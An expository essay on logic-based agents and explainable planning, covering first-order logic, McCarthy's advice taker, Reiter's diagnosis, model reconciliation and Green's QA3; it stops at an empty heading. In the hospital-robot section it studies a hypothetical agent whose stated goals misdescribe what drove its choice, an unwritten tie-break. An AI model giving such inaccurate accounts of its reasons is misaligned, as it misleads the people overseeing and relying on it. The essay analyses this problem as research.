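# Could a logic-based agent with a comprehensive knowledge base plan, reason from first principles and explain its own objectives?

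## The claim, and what a logic-based agent is

A logic-based agent is a computer program that stores what it knows as sentences in a formal language and decides what to do by working out what follows from them. These sentences make up its *knowledge base*. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, set out the idea in 1958. A person can read the sentences and correct them one at a time, and the program draws its conclusions by rules that logicians understand well. Neither is true of a neural network, whose knowledge is spread across many numerical weights. People have therefore long hoped that a logic-based agent could act sensibly and also explain what it was trying to do and why.

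*Symbolic Artificial Intelligence and First Order Logic* (LeBouthillier, 1999), a tutorial for readers of *The Robot Builder*, claimed that a robot with a complex knowledge base could "reason from first principles, reason about its goals", work out how its actions interact, and plan. LeBouthillier's model of such a knowledge base was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge in a language close to logic. He also named two working examples: Flakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and Remote Agent, NASA's software aboard the Deep Space One spacecraft. He conceded that his account left out learning and how information gets into the robot, though he thought that "the mechanism to reason with knowledge is well understood". This is a large concession, because a robot with false information about its surroundings can reason flawlessly and still reach false conclusions.

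An agent can reason about a goal without being able to explain it. For example, a program can break "reach the depot" into "reach the bridge" and "cross it" without keeping any record that a person could question. Explaining an objective means answering someone's questions, which range from what a single step was for to why the agent has the goal at all. The answers must also identify what actually produced the behaviour, since a plausible story is easy to invent. LeBouthillier's wording therefore falls short of the claim that a logic-based agent could explain its own objectives, which needs separate evidence.

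The question covers three capacities, and a system may have one without the others. Planning is finding a course of action that achieves a goal. Reasoning from first principles is working out an answer from basic descriptions of how things work, rather than looking up a stored one. Explaining objectives is truthfully telling a questioner what the agent was trying to achieve and why. For example, a car's navigation unit plans routes but doesn't explain its objectives. A program that finds the broken gate in a circuit may reason from first principles but have no meaningful goals to explain.

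### First-order logic, and what follows from what

First-order logic is a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations, with symbols for "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Gelfond and Kahl, in *Knowledge Representation, Reasoning, and the Design of Intelligent Agents*, begin their textbook with a family of three. In first-order notation, part of their example looks like this:

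```
father(john, sam)
mother(alice, sam)
∀x ∀y ( father(x, y) → parent(x, y) )
∀x ∀y ( mother(x, y) → parent(x, y) )
```

The last two lines are rules. If x is y's father or mother, then x is y's parent. Substituting John for x and Sam for y in the father rule gives "if John is Sam's father, then John is Sam's parent". The knowledge base already contains the "if" part, so the program may add the "then" part, parent(john, sam).

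A knowledge base *entails* a sentence if the sentence is true in every situation in which the whole knowledge base is true. The four lines above entail that John is Sam's parent, and also that somebody is Sam's parent (∃x parent(x, sam)). They do not entail that Sam is Alice's son. No line mentions sons, so there are situations in which all four lines are true and son(sam, alice) is false. A human reader supplies the missing definition without noticing, but the program can use it only once somebody has written it down.

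Entailment depends on truth in every possible situation, and there are usually infinitely many, so no computer can check them one by one. Instead, the program applies fixed rules of inference to the sentences themselves, as with John above. A set of rules is *sound* if it proves only sentences that the knowledge base entails, and *complete* if it proves all of them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that first-order logic has rules with both properties. Sound rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, but if any premise is false, the conclusion may be false too.

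Because first-order logic is complete, a program can search for a proof by listing every possible proof in order of length and checking each one. If the knowledge base entails the sentence, the program will eventually find a proof. If it does not, the search may never end. Suppose the family knowledge base also holds person(sam) and a rule that the mother of any person is a person, and a program is asked whether Rex, the dog, is a person. A program that draws every conclusion it can will derive that Sam's mother is a person, then that her mother is, and so on without end. A cleverer program could recognise that no proof exists in this case, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can do so in every case. First-order logic is therefore *semi-decidable*, meaning that a program can find a proof whenever one exists but cannot always determine that none does.

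According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning*, a proving program stops when it finds a proof, detects that there is none, or runs out of resources. An agent that runs out of time has not learned whether the sentence it was trying to prove is true, but it still has to do something. What it does then depends partly on the time limit, which no stored sentence mentions. Designers can make the language decidable by restricting it, but the agent can then represent less about the world. Propositional logic, which drops "for all" and "there exists", is decidable, and so is Datalog, which Gelfond and Kahl describe as limited to domains with a finite number of objects.

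A logic-based agent needs a working cycle as well as a knowledge base and a proving program. Roch's *Logical Agents*, a set of lecture slides that follows Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, describes this cycle as Tell, Ask, Tell. The agent adds what it has just perceived to the knowledge base as time-stamped sentences. It then asks the knowledge base which action to take, which is the step where inference happens, records the action and starts again. In Gelfond and Kahl's version, the agent checks its observations against what it expected, selects a goal, searches for a plan, carries out the first part of the plan and goes back to observing. They leave open whether the agent selects its goal by priorities, by asking a user, or even at random. An agent that chose its goal at random could explain every step towards it but could give no reason for pursuing that goal rather than another.

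### The advice taker

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958), presented at a symposium of the National Physical Laboratory in England in November 1958, started this line of work. It described the *advice taker*, a program that McCarthy planned to build with Marvin Minsky but had not yet begun to write. Earlier programs could already prove theorems in logic and geometry, but their methods of searching for a proof were written into the program code. McCarthy wanted to express those methods in the logical language too, so that a person could change them by adding a sentence.

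McCarthy expected that people could improve the program's behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little knowledge of its internal workings. *Programs with Common Sense* defines a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. McCarthy was contrasting this with ordinary programming, in which we instruct a computer by a list of commands. We instruct a person mostly by describing the situation and adding a few words about what we want. Commands run faster, but descriptions can draw on what the listener already knows, and their order matters less, which makes it easier to add an afterthought.

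His worked example is a man who sits at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. His car is at home as well. Sixteen premises cover the case. Some give locations, such as at(I, desk) and at(car, home). Others lay down that a thing at a place is also at any larger place around it, that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, and that going somewhere puts one there. The goal is a premise like the rest: want(at(I, airport)). The final premise turns thought into action, and in slightly tidied notation it reads:

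```
x ∧ canachult(x, prog(y, z), w) ∧ want(w) → do(y)
```

McCarthy's term "canachult" means that when x holds, one can carry out a program that ultimately brings about w. The program here, prog(y, z), is y followed by z. If x holds now, the program would achieve w, and the agent wants w, then the agent is to do y.

The deduction takes eight steps. The man can walk from the desk to the car, and if he does, he will be at the car. He can then drive to the airport, and if he does, he will be at the airport. The program joins the walk and the drive into a two-part plan and derives do(go(desk, car, walking)). That sentence is a command, so the program carries it out.

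This derivation shows why the approach appeals to anyone who hopes for explanations. The wish to be at the airport is one of the premises from which the command follows, so a program that kept its proof could look up the purpose of walking to the car. But the proof contains no reason for the wish itself, which McCarthy put in by hand to set the problem.

In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, assigned the work to a proposed "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and raised three technical objections. First, if "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", it is not transitive, since otherwise everything would be next to everything else. Second, the example ignored time, although getting to an airport depends mostly on time. Third, the conclusion could hardly follow in any serious sense, since it might be cheaper to call a taxi, or the man might cancel his flight.

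The taxi objection is stronger than it may look, because McCarthy's final premise has no place for costs. If premises about taxis were added, the program could prove "walk to the car" and "go to the telephone" equally well, since each is the first step of a plan that ends at the airport. The knowledge base would then contain the purpose of the step the program took, but not the reason it took that step instead of the other. That reason might be only the order in which it found the proofs.

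Bar-Hillel's main complaint was that a machine given countless millions of facts would still have to pick out the few it needed as premises. He did not believe that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into those that bear on an arbitrary problem and those that do not. McCarthy had seen this difficulty, and wrote that any intelligence the advice taker had would lie in the procedures that choose the premises, not in the routine that draws conclusions from them. He sketched a filing system. Starting from want(at(I, airport)), the program would look for sentences filed under that goal, then under wanting to be at any place, then under wanting in general, collecting premises along the way. He suggested that the program would follow many of these retrieval rules without reasoning about them. If so, the rules would affect the decision without appearing in the proof, and an explanation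 read off from the proof would leave them out.

In his reply McCarthy said that "at" was a convenient label for the relation between a place and a sub-place, and that he had meant the example to illustrate kinds of reasoning, not to pose a practical problem. He said the logic was meant to be faultless, "although its premises cannot be guaranteed". He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but held that the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that the complexity would be easy to add once they were solved there. This seems a fair answer on the transitivity of "at", but on relevance it only promises a solution, and the paper itself left the formal treatment of the retrieval rules to a later paper. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) recalled that the programme had seemed difficult to him from the moment he proposed it. LeBouthillier's remark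 that the mechanism of reasoning is well understood is true of the rules of inference, but much less true of choosing what to apply them to.

### Two meanings of "from first principles"

LeBouthillier gave "first principles" no technical meaning. His example of deduction is that Socrates is mortal because he is a man. Researchers use the phrase in two more exact ways, one for planning and one for finding faults.

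An agent plans from first principles when it builds its plan from descriptions of single actions. The advice taker was meant to do this by combining a premise about walking with a premise about driving, without being given the rule that trips to the airport begin with a walk to the car. The alternative is a *plan library*, a store of ready-made procedures, each marked with the goal it serves and the conditions for its use. Libraries are quick to consult, but they are laborious to write and don't help in situations their writers did not foresee. Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren (2025) report in *Generalised BDI Planning* that most agents built around beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), a popular design, still choose from such libraries. They attribute this to the weakness of planning programs when researchers built the first BDI agents. Others have since added first-principles planning bit by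 bit, but by their account the core of the design still relies on plan libraries.

For finding faults, Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave the phrase a mathematical definition. The program starts from a description of how a device is built and how each part normally behaves, SD, together with an observation, OBS. A special predicate, AB, marks a component as abnormal. If the description, the observation and the assumption that no component is abnormal contradict one another, something has broken. A diagnosis is then a smallest set Δ of components, in the sense that no part of it would do alone, for which

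```
SD ∪ OBS ∪ { AB(c) : c in Δ } ∪ { ¬AB(c) : c not in Δ }
```

is consistent. In words: blame only as many parts as you must to remove the contradiction.

Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has two exclusive-or gates, X1 and X2, two and-gates, A1 and A2, and an or-gate, O1. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, but the faulty circuit outputs 1 and 0. The wrong sum means that X1 and X2 cannot both be working correctly. The wrong carry means that X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be working correctly. A diagnosis must include at least one gate from each of these groups and no unnecessary gates, which leaves three candidates: X1 alone, X2 with O1, or X2 with A2. Reiter proved that diagnoses always arise in this way from groups of components that cannot all be working correctly.

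The program never used a rule such as "when the carry is wrong, suspect the or-gate". Reiter contrasts his approach with programs that rely on such codified experience, giving the medical system MYCIN as an example. The adder program can also explain why a gate is suspect by identifying the group of gates that cannot all be working, whereas a rule of thumb states only that a fault usually accompanies certain symptoms.

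The method is limited because Reiter's definition depends on testing whether a set of sentences is consistent, which no procedure can do for first-order logic in general. The test is decidable for switching circuits like the adder, so a program can carry out the method there. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, described a similar limit in practice. They considered generating and testing fault hypotheses a solved problem for simple, static devices. Difficulties arose when devices were complex or dynamic, or when components failed in ways the programs did not hypothesise.

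Under both meanings, one can test LeBouthillier's phrase by removing the stored plans, or the stored links between symptoms and faults, and seeing whether the program still finds the answer. In both cases the principles are whatever somebody entered into the program, not laws of nature.

### A sparrow that is not a bird

LeBouthillier's article contains, presumably by a slip, a neat example of what that can lead to. To show how a rule can combine two conditions, he wrote that a bird is a mammal which uniquely has feathers, and formalised it so:

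```
∀x ( mammal(x) ∧ has-feathers(x) → bird(x) )
```

Suppose an agent's only rule for identifying birds is that anything that has feathers and is a mammal is a bird. Given an accurate description of a sparrow, which has feathers but is not a mammal, the agent will never conclude that the sparrow is a bird, however long it reasons. Yet the rule counts as true in logic, because no mammal has feathers and so the rule never applies to anything. An agent can therefore store only true sentences and make only sound inferences, and still fail to recognise a sparrow as a bird.

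One could try to fix this by telling the agent, falsely, that the sparrow is a mammal. It would then correctly conclude that the sparrow is a bird. Bar-Hillel accepted in 1958 that false premises can lead to right conclusions, but thought it bad advice to let a machine work that way consistently. If the agent also had a rule that mammal mothers suckle their young, it would wrongly conclude that mother sparrows do too.

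Without the repair, the agent's answer depends on how its designers meant the rule. If the arrow runs only one way, the agent can prove neither that the sparrow is a bird nor that it is not, so it should answer that it does not know. But many systems treat whatever they cannot prove as false, and LeBouthillier's English sentence reads like a definition, with the arrow running both ways. In either case, the agent concludes that the sparrow is not a bird. An agent with the definition can give its reasons in full: a bird is a mammal with feathers, this animal is not a mammal, therefore it is not a bird. This explanation accurately reports what the agent has stored and how it reasoned, but the conclusion is false.

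## What an agent needs in order to explain its own objectives

A person can ask an agent five questions about what it is trying to do and why, and the agent needs a different kind of record to answer each one.

1. *What did you do, or what do you intend to do?* The agent needs a log of its actions and a copy of the plan it is following.
2. *What was this step for?* It needs a link from each step to the subgoal that the step serves. A subgoal is a goal that the agent adopts only as a means to another.
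3. *Why this and not that?* It needs the alternatives it rejected, with the reason against each.
4. *Why do you have this goal at all?* It needs to know where the goal came from and what makes it worth pursuing.
5. *Is the goal you have named what really drove your choice?* It needs an accurate description of its own decision procedure.

An agent that plans by proof, as the advice taker was meant to, produces most of the first two records as it plans. Recording rejected alternatives, reasons for goals and a description of the procedure takes extra work, since the agent can act without them. A goal's origin ("the pharmacist told me to") also differs from its justification ("a patient is due a dose at noon"). The medical program MYCIN had a similar gap, since it could list the rules it had used but could not justify them.

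### A robot on its way to a ward

Suppose a hospital robot in the pharmacy has to bring a box of medicine to a ward, but its battery is nearly flat. It has descriptions of four kinds of action, each listing what must be true beforehand (the *preconditions*) and what the action changes (its *effects*).

```
pick-up(m, x)
  needs:        at(robot, x), at(m, x)
  makes true:   holding(m)
  makes false:  at(m, x)

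go(x, y)
  needs:        at(robot, x), enough-charge(x, y)
  makes true:   at(robot, y)
  makes false:  at(robot, x)

charge(x)
  needs:        at(robot, x), charger(x)
  makes true:   enough-charge(y, z), for all places y and z

put-down(m, x)
  needs:        at(robot, x), holding(m)
  makes true:   at(m, x)
  makes false:  holding(m)
```

The goal is at(medicine, ward). At the start the battery holds enough charge to reach the east charger but not the ward. (To keep things short, the descriptions ignore the charge that a journey uses up.) The robot's plan has five steps: pick up the medicine, go to the east charger, charge, go to the ward, and put the medicine down. While building the plan, the program can store which later step needs the effect of each earlier one. Planning researchers call these records *causal links*:

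```
pick up         gives  holding(medicine)          to  put down
go to charger   gives  at(robot, east)            to  charge, go to ward
charge          gives  enough-charge(east, ward)  to  go to ward
go to ward      gives  at(robot, ward)            to  put down
put down        gives  at(medicine, ward)         to  the goal
```

A nurse finds the robot at the charger and questions it. The program uses the log to answer what the robot has done and the plan to answer what it will do next. If she asks why it is charging, the program follows the links forward from that step. Charging gives the robot enough power to drive to the ward, where it can put down the medicine, which achieves the goal.

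Links like these matter more in longer plans. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did so to maintain supply during the evening peak, when demand would be too high to reconfigure the network. An engineer who looked only at the afternoon would see no reason for the step.

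If the nurse asks why the robot did not drive straight to the ward, the answer is that enough-charge(pharmacy, ward) was false. The program found this out when it considered that drive, but many programs discard such failures, so it can give this answer only if it kept a record of this one. Her last question is why the robot is delivering medicine at all. The plan doesn't contain the answer, so somebody must have stored the facts that the pharmacist requested the delivery and that a patient needs the dose.

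### A preference that nobody wrote down

With a second charger to the west, the robot has two routes from the pharmacy to the ward. The eastern route has a 20-metre corridor to the charger and a 90-metre corridor from there to the ward, while the western corridors are 30 and 40 metres. Both routes allow a five-step plan. The robot's search program looks for the plan with the fewest steps and breaks ties by choosing the one that begins with the shorter corridor, so the robot goes east and drives 110 metres instead of 70. A programmer wrote this tie-break into the search code, and the knowledge base contains no sentence about it.

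Everything the robot has told the nurse is still true. It did drive to the charger, the charging does serve the delivery, it could not have gone straight to the ward, and the pharmacist did ask. But if she asks whether the delivery decided its choice of charger, and it consults its stored goals and says yes, its answer is false. The delivery explains why the robot went to a charger, but either charger would have served, and the robot used its tie-break rule to choose between them. One can check this by lengthening the first eastern corridor to 35 metres. The robot will then go west, although its goal and all its stored reasons are unchanged.

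An agent's *operative objective* is whatever in fact determines its choices, so the robot's includes the tie-break as well as the goal of making the delivery. For the nurse's purposes, it may be right to treat the delivery as the real objective and the tie-break as a detail. But a manager who wants faster deliveries would search the knowledge base for the cause of the long route and find nothing to correct.

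The agent needs a description of its search procedure and a way to keep that description true when the procedure changes. If a programmer added a sentence saying that the search prefers plans that begin with a short corridor, the robot could answer the nurse correctly until a programmer changed the search and forgot to update the sentence.

### Having a goal and having a sentence about it

The robot's goal, at(medicine, ward), is a sentence about a box and a ward. It does not mention the robot, the pharmacist or the fact that anyone wants anything. The robot has this goal because its search program keeps looking until it finds a plan that makes the sentence true. A sentence *about* the goal is something else:

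```
has-goal(robot, at(medicine, ward))
requested(pharmacist, at(medicine, ward))
```

In first-order logic, a predicate such as has-goal takes names of things as arguments, not whole sentences. So in these two lines, at(medicine, ward) must name a condition rather than assert that the medicine has arrived. McCarthy's premise want(at(I, airport)) uses at(I, airport) in the same way. Logicians are careful with such names because unrestricted use of them leads to paradoxes of self-reference.

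The robot can deliver medicine without any sentences about its goals in its knowledge base, but it cannot reason about the delivery as a goal. Suppose the pharmacist cancels the order. A sensible rule would be that the robot drops a goal when the person who requested it cancels it. The program can apply this rule only if the knowledge base records the robot's goals and who requested them. Without that information, the robot will deliver the medicine anyway. It will also be unable to say which of two conflicting goals matters more, or why it has either.

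A sentence about a goal can also be false. If somebody added has-goal(robot, short-journeys) to the knowledge base but the search program ignored it, the robot would say it cared about short journeys and still drive the extra 40 metres. Designers can prevent this by making the search program read its goals from the has-goal sentences, so that changing a sentence changes the behaviour. The stated goals are then the ones the program uses, but they still don't include the tie-break.

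### Answering by replanning

*Explainable planning* research tries to make planning programs answer questions about their plans. Much of it concerns *contrastive* questions, which ask why the program did one thing rather than another. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. All but 11 asked "why", and the researchers classed about 90% of all the questions as contrastive. That percentage depends partly on how they classified the questions. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was used "rather than not being used", and a person who asks this may simply want to know what the action is for.

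Fox and colleagues proposed answering contrastive questions by making the planner try the questioner's alternative. In their example, two rovers collect samples and photographs. The original plan takes 53.003 units of time and has Rover0 collect a rock sample. A user asks why Rover1 didn't collect it instead. The researchers removed Rover0's sampling action from the available actions and ran the planner again. The new plan takes 63.006 units, so the answer is that using Rover1 would take about ten units longer.

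Fox and colleagues admitted that this is not very satisfying, because Rover1 does everything in the new plan and the user may ask why. They then required Rover0 to achieve some goal without sampling the rock, and the planner could not find a plan. It failed because, in the problem specification, Rover0 cannot reach the soil sample and only Rover1 has a camera that can take the required picture. Replanning showed that the alternative was worse, but somebody still had to work out why.

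Another problem with this method is that if the user's alternative is an extra action, such as driving somewhere else first, the planner may undo it and return to its original plan. Forbidding an immediate return does not help much, since the planner can return a few steps later. In that case the program can at least report how much worse the detour made the plan.

Replanning saves the agent from storing the alternatives it rejected, because it can reconstruct them on request. But the answer compares two plans without showing how the program chose between them. If the nurse asks why the robot did not use the west charger, replanning gives her a route that is 40 metres shorter than the one the robot chose. She learns that the robot chose badly, but not that a tie-break caused the choice.

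This also happens with real planners. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions for 12 benchmark problems and turned each into a constraint, such as "do not use this action". The planner failed to solve 86 of the 840 resulting problems in the time allowed. On the harder problems, however, many constraints led to better plans. In one warehouse problem, a random constraint shortened the plan from about 256 time units to about 171. If a user had asked why the planner made the choice that this constraint ruled out, the correct answer would have been that there was no good reason for it.

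Krarup and colleagues say that their explanations cannot directly address questions about the planning process, because the method works with any planner. This follows from how the field divides up its work. Fox and colleagues cite the planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that a domain description should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that it should state what actions do and leave the planner to decide how to search. The knowledge base will therefore contain no sentence about how the planner chooses.

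A planner could report its *heuristic*, the estimate of the remaining distance to the goal that guides its search. In slides on explainable planning, Magazzeni (2019) called this a "quick (and useless)" answer to someone who asks why the program did not do something else. It probably is useless to a nurse, but if the heuristic determined the choice, it is the true explanation. The explanation that people find helpful may therefore differ from the one that gives the real cause.

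Some users want the latter. Krarup and colleagues had 20 people question a plan for warehouse robots. All 20 could see the new plan beside the old one, but for ten the system also highlighted the differences and the costs, so the study measured the effect of highlighting rather than replanning. Those ten gave a median satisfaction of 4 on a five-point scale, against 3 for the rest. (The paper describes the direction of the scale inconsistently, but it interprets 4 as "somewhat agree".) One participant, asked what a good explanation should contain, wanted to see "the logic behind the reason" for choosing an action.

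An agent can also answer contrastive questions without replanning. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, does this for belief-desire-intention agents, using a stored tree that connects each action to the goals above it. In his example, an agent that wants coffee can get it from the kitchen with a staff card, from its colleague Ann's office, or from a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. When asked why it fetched the card, the program lists six factors, including that it wanted kitchen coffee and that Ann was out. When asked why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, it lists only the two factors relevant to that choice, which are that it had its own card and preferred to use it. In tests with people, Winikoff found some evidence that participants preferred these contrastive answers, but no clear benefit from giving explanations at all.

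Saying that an agent "preferred" an option can mislead. In Winikoff's method, if the agent chose freely among several options, the program infers that it valued the one it took above any other that was available. For the hospital robot, this rule would produce the statement that the robot valued the east charger more than the west one. The nurse would reasonably think that the east charger was better in some way, when the robot had only broken a tie. Designers can make the explanation more precise by adding information about what each option is good for, but they must then make sure that the agent uses this information to choose.

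Most of this work explains actions and takes the goals as given. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) deals instead with users who have more goals than a plan can satisfy. For example, a parent may want to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so a plan can include either but not both. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, a planning program computes that the parent would have to drop the match. Language models translate the question and the answer. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues made the system suggest some. Even an agent with all the records it needs may explain little if people don't know what to ask it.

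### Correcting the listener's model

Replanning helps when the listener has an alternative in mind. Often, though, the plan looks strange because the listener is mistaken about the situation or about what the robot can do. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat explanation as correcting that mistake. The robot has a model of the task, consisting of the initial situation, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of the actions. The listener has another model, which may differ from it. The robot's plan π is the cheapest in its own model but not in the listener's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model, and it is *complete* if the corrected model M satisfies

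```
C(π, M) = C*(M)
```

where C(π, M) is the cost of the robot's plan in M and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan. In words: once the listener has accepted the corrections, no other plan looks better.

Their example is Fetch, a robot with an arm, which must tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know it may topple expects it only to pick up the block, move and put the block down, so the tucking seems pointless. To explain its plan, the robot only needs to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm. In the person's corrected model, the three-step plan no longer works, and the robot's plan is the shortest one that does.

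The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot's model. Suppose the person later learns, correctly, that moving also requires a lowered torso. In the robot's model, tucking the arm lowers the torso too, but the person doesn't know that, so the plan now looks as if it would fail. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define *monotonic* explanations, which stay valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. They are safer but usually longer.

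The corrections can also concern goals. To search for the smallest set of corrections, the program describes each model by a list of statements, such as "move has the precondition *hand-tucked*". For every condition *f* in the goal, the list contains the statement "goal-has-*f*". This statement is about the goal and is separate from *f* itself. It would allow a robot to correct someone who is wrong about its goal.

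If the nurse thinks the hospital robot's battery is full, she expects a three-step plan and sees five steps. The robot could explain its stop by telling her that the charge would not have lasted to the ward, which makes the five-step plan the shortest in her model too. This counts as a complete explanation, but it gives no reason for going east, because the plan that uses the west charger has just as few steps. If she compares plans by distance instead, no true correction will make a 110-metre route the shortest while a 70-metre one is available. The definition also assumes that the robot's plan is optimal, which many planners do not guarantee. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and points out that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities.

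*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up, tested whether people find such corrections natural, using a mock search-and-rescue task in which rubble had made the human commander's map out of date. In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans each by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve of them could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly marked the smallest set of changes that made the plan optimal on the commander's map. Many in the first group added notes in their own words, and people in both groups were surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

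In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best possible. They won 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation were mostly right afterwards. But people also asked for one about a third of the time when the plan was already the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the caution that the scoring encouraged and to people being imperfect planners. The mathematical definition assumes a listener who can work out the best plan, and these listeners often could not be sure that they had. The robot's and the person's models differed only in their maps, so the experiments did not test whether a robot can correct a person's beliefs about its goals.

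The 2017 theory also assumes that the robot has a model of what the listener believes, which is seldom realistic. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. The user asks, for example, why the robot cannot grasp a purple mug. A language model matches the words of the question against the robot's records of the objects it knows, the actions it can perform now, the objects it currently sees, and the actions blocked by an unmet precondition. The robot then reports the mismatch that explains the problem, in this case that it sees no purple mug. It doesn't need a full model of the user's beliefs, because it gets the relevant part from the question.

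The user may also be right when the agent is wrong. Belle's *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) gives a logical account that separates what is true from what the agent knows, so it covers agents with false beliefs whose users correct them. Besch and colleagues implement such corrections. If their robot refuses an action because it believes that the microwave is closed, the user can reply "But the microwave is open!" and the program overwrites its record. This makes the robot's beliefs only as reliable as the person who last corrected them. If the user is mistaken, the robot will explain its next action faithfully, but the explanation will rest on the false belief that the microwave is open.

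## Planning by proof: QA3, Shakey and their successors

The hospital robot's action descriptions list what each action makes true and false, and its planning program assumes that everything else stays the same, for example that driving to the charger does not move the ward. A program that accepts only what follows from its knowledge base cannot take this for granted, as people do. In the 1960s researchers tried to make programs plan by logical proof alone, but this difficulty soon forced them to compromise.

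### Situations

In the advice taker's premises, at(I, desk) was simply true, with no indication of when. That works until the man gets up. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with this by means of the *situation calculus*, a way of writing about change in first-order logic. A *situation* is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one completely, so the program stores only some facts about it. A *fluent* is anything that can differ from one situation to another, such as where a person is, and it takes the situation as an extra argument. The expression result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p does σ in situation s. One of their examples, with the names spelled out, concerns a safe:

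```
at(person, safe, s) ∧ has(person, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe)
    → open(safe, result(person, unlock(safe, key), s))
```

In words, if a person is at a safe and has a key that fits it, the safe will be open after the person unlocks it with that key.

McCarthy and Hayes wanted such sentences for a "reasoning program" that would look for a strategy it could prove would work, then carry it out. Its goals, its subgoals and its assessment of its own progress would all be sentences in its language. Such a program would have had the sentences about goals that the hospital robot needed to drop a cancelled delivery. But McCarthy and Hayes dealt only with how to represent the world, not with how a program might find its proofs. They also described a simpler machine, the Missouri program, whose motto was "Show me" and which would wait for a person to prove that it should do something.

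### Reading a plan off a proof

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wrote QA3, a program that found the proofs itself. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) describes how QA3 turns planning into proving that there is a situation in which the goal is true. If QA3 has to construct that situation to prove that it exists, the construction is the plan.

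His introductory example is a box (he calls it object1) that a robot can push from b to c and from c to d. In slightly tidied notation, the knowledge base is:

```
A1   at(box, b, S1)
A2   ∀s ( at(box, b, s) → at(box, c, push(b, c, s)) )
A3   ∀s ( at(box, c, s) → at(box, d, push(c, d, s)) )
```

S1 is the starting situation, and push(b, c, s) is the situation that results from pushing the box from b to c in situation s. The goal is to have the box at d, so the question is whether ∃s at(box, d, s) follows.

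QA3 used *resolution*, a method of proof by contradiction. The program assumes that the goal is false in every situation and combines this assumption with the axioms until nothing is left of it. Green's addition was to attach a marker, ANSWER(s), that keeps track of which situation the proof is about:

```
1   ¬at(box, d, s) ∨ ANSWER(s)                            the goal, negated
2   ¬at(box, c, s) ∨ ANSWER(push(c, d, s))                from 1 and A3
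3   ¬at(box, b, s) ∨ ANSWER(push(c, d, push(b, c, s)))    from 2 and A2
4   ANSWER(push(c, d, push(b, c, S1)))                    from 3 and A1
```

Line 1 means that either the box is not at d in s, or s is an answer. By A3, pushing the box from c puts it at d, so line 2 reduces the problem to finding a situation in which the box is at c. Line 3 uses A2 in the same way to reduce it to finding one in which the box is at b. A1 provides that situation, and only the answer remains. Reading the answer from the inside out gives the plan, which is to push the box from b to c and then from c to d.

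Like the advice taker's derivation, the proof contains the purpose of each step but no reason for the goal. Line 3 shows that the program added the push from b to c because the other push required the box to be at c.

Proving that a suitable situation exists does not always produce a plan that an agent can use. In another of Green's examples, an automaton at a can take action i, which leads to either b or c, but nobody knows which. Action j leads from b to the goal, and action k leads there from c. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer is "i and then j, or i and then k", which doesn't tell the automaton which action to take after i. Once Green supplied axioms for testing the automaton's location and acting on the result, the method gave a usable plan: do i, then do j if at b and k otherwise. McCarthy and Hayes described a similar problem. Dialling a safe's combination opens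 the safe, so a program can prove that "dial the combination" will work for somebody who doesn't know the combination. They therefore counted a strategy as feasible only if it used the person's own idea of the combination, and added a separate premise that this idea was correct.

Green also tried QA3 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 13 axioms and three discs, QA3 easily found the seven-move solution, generating 98 clauses and discarding 73 of them as redundant. Other ways of writing the puzzle in logic produced no solution, and Green warned that four discs could be much harder. QA3 could first solve the puzzle with three discs, store the result and then try four, but he conceded that this might count as cheating, since a person would have told the machine which subproblem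 to solve.

Whether QA3 found a plan therefore depended on how somebody had phrased the axioms and on the order in which the program combined them. Neither appears in the finished proof. Green had partly addressed this by describing the prover's problem-solving strategy in first-order logic. He thought this might one day let the program modify its strategy, but judged such problems well beyond what it could handle. An agent would need this kind of description to say what really drove its choice.

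### The frame problem

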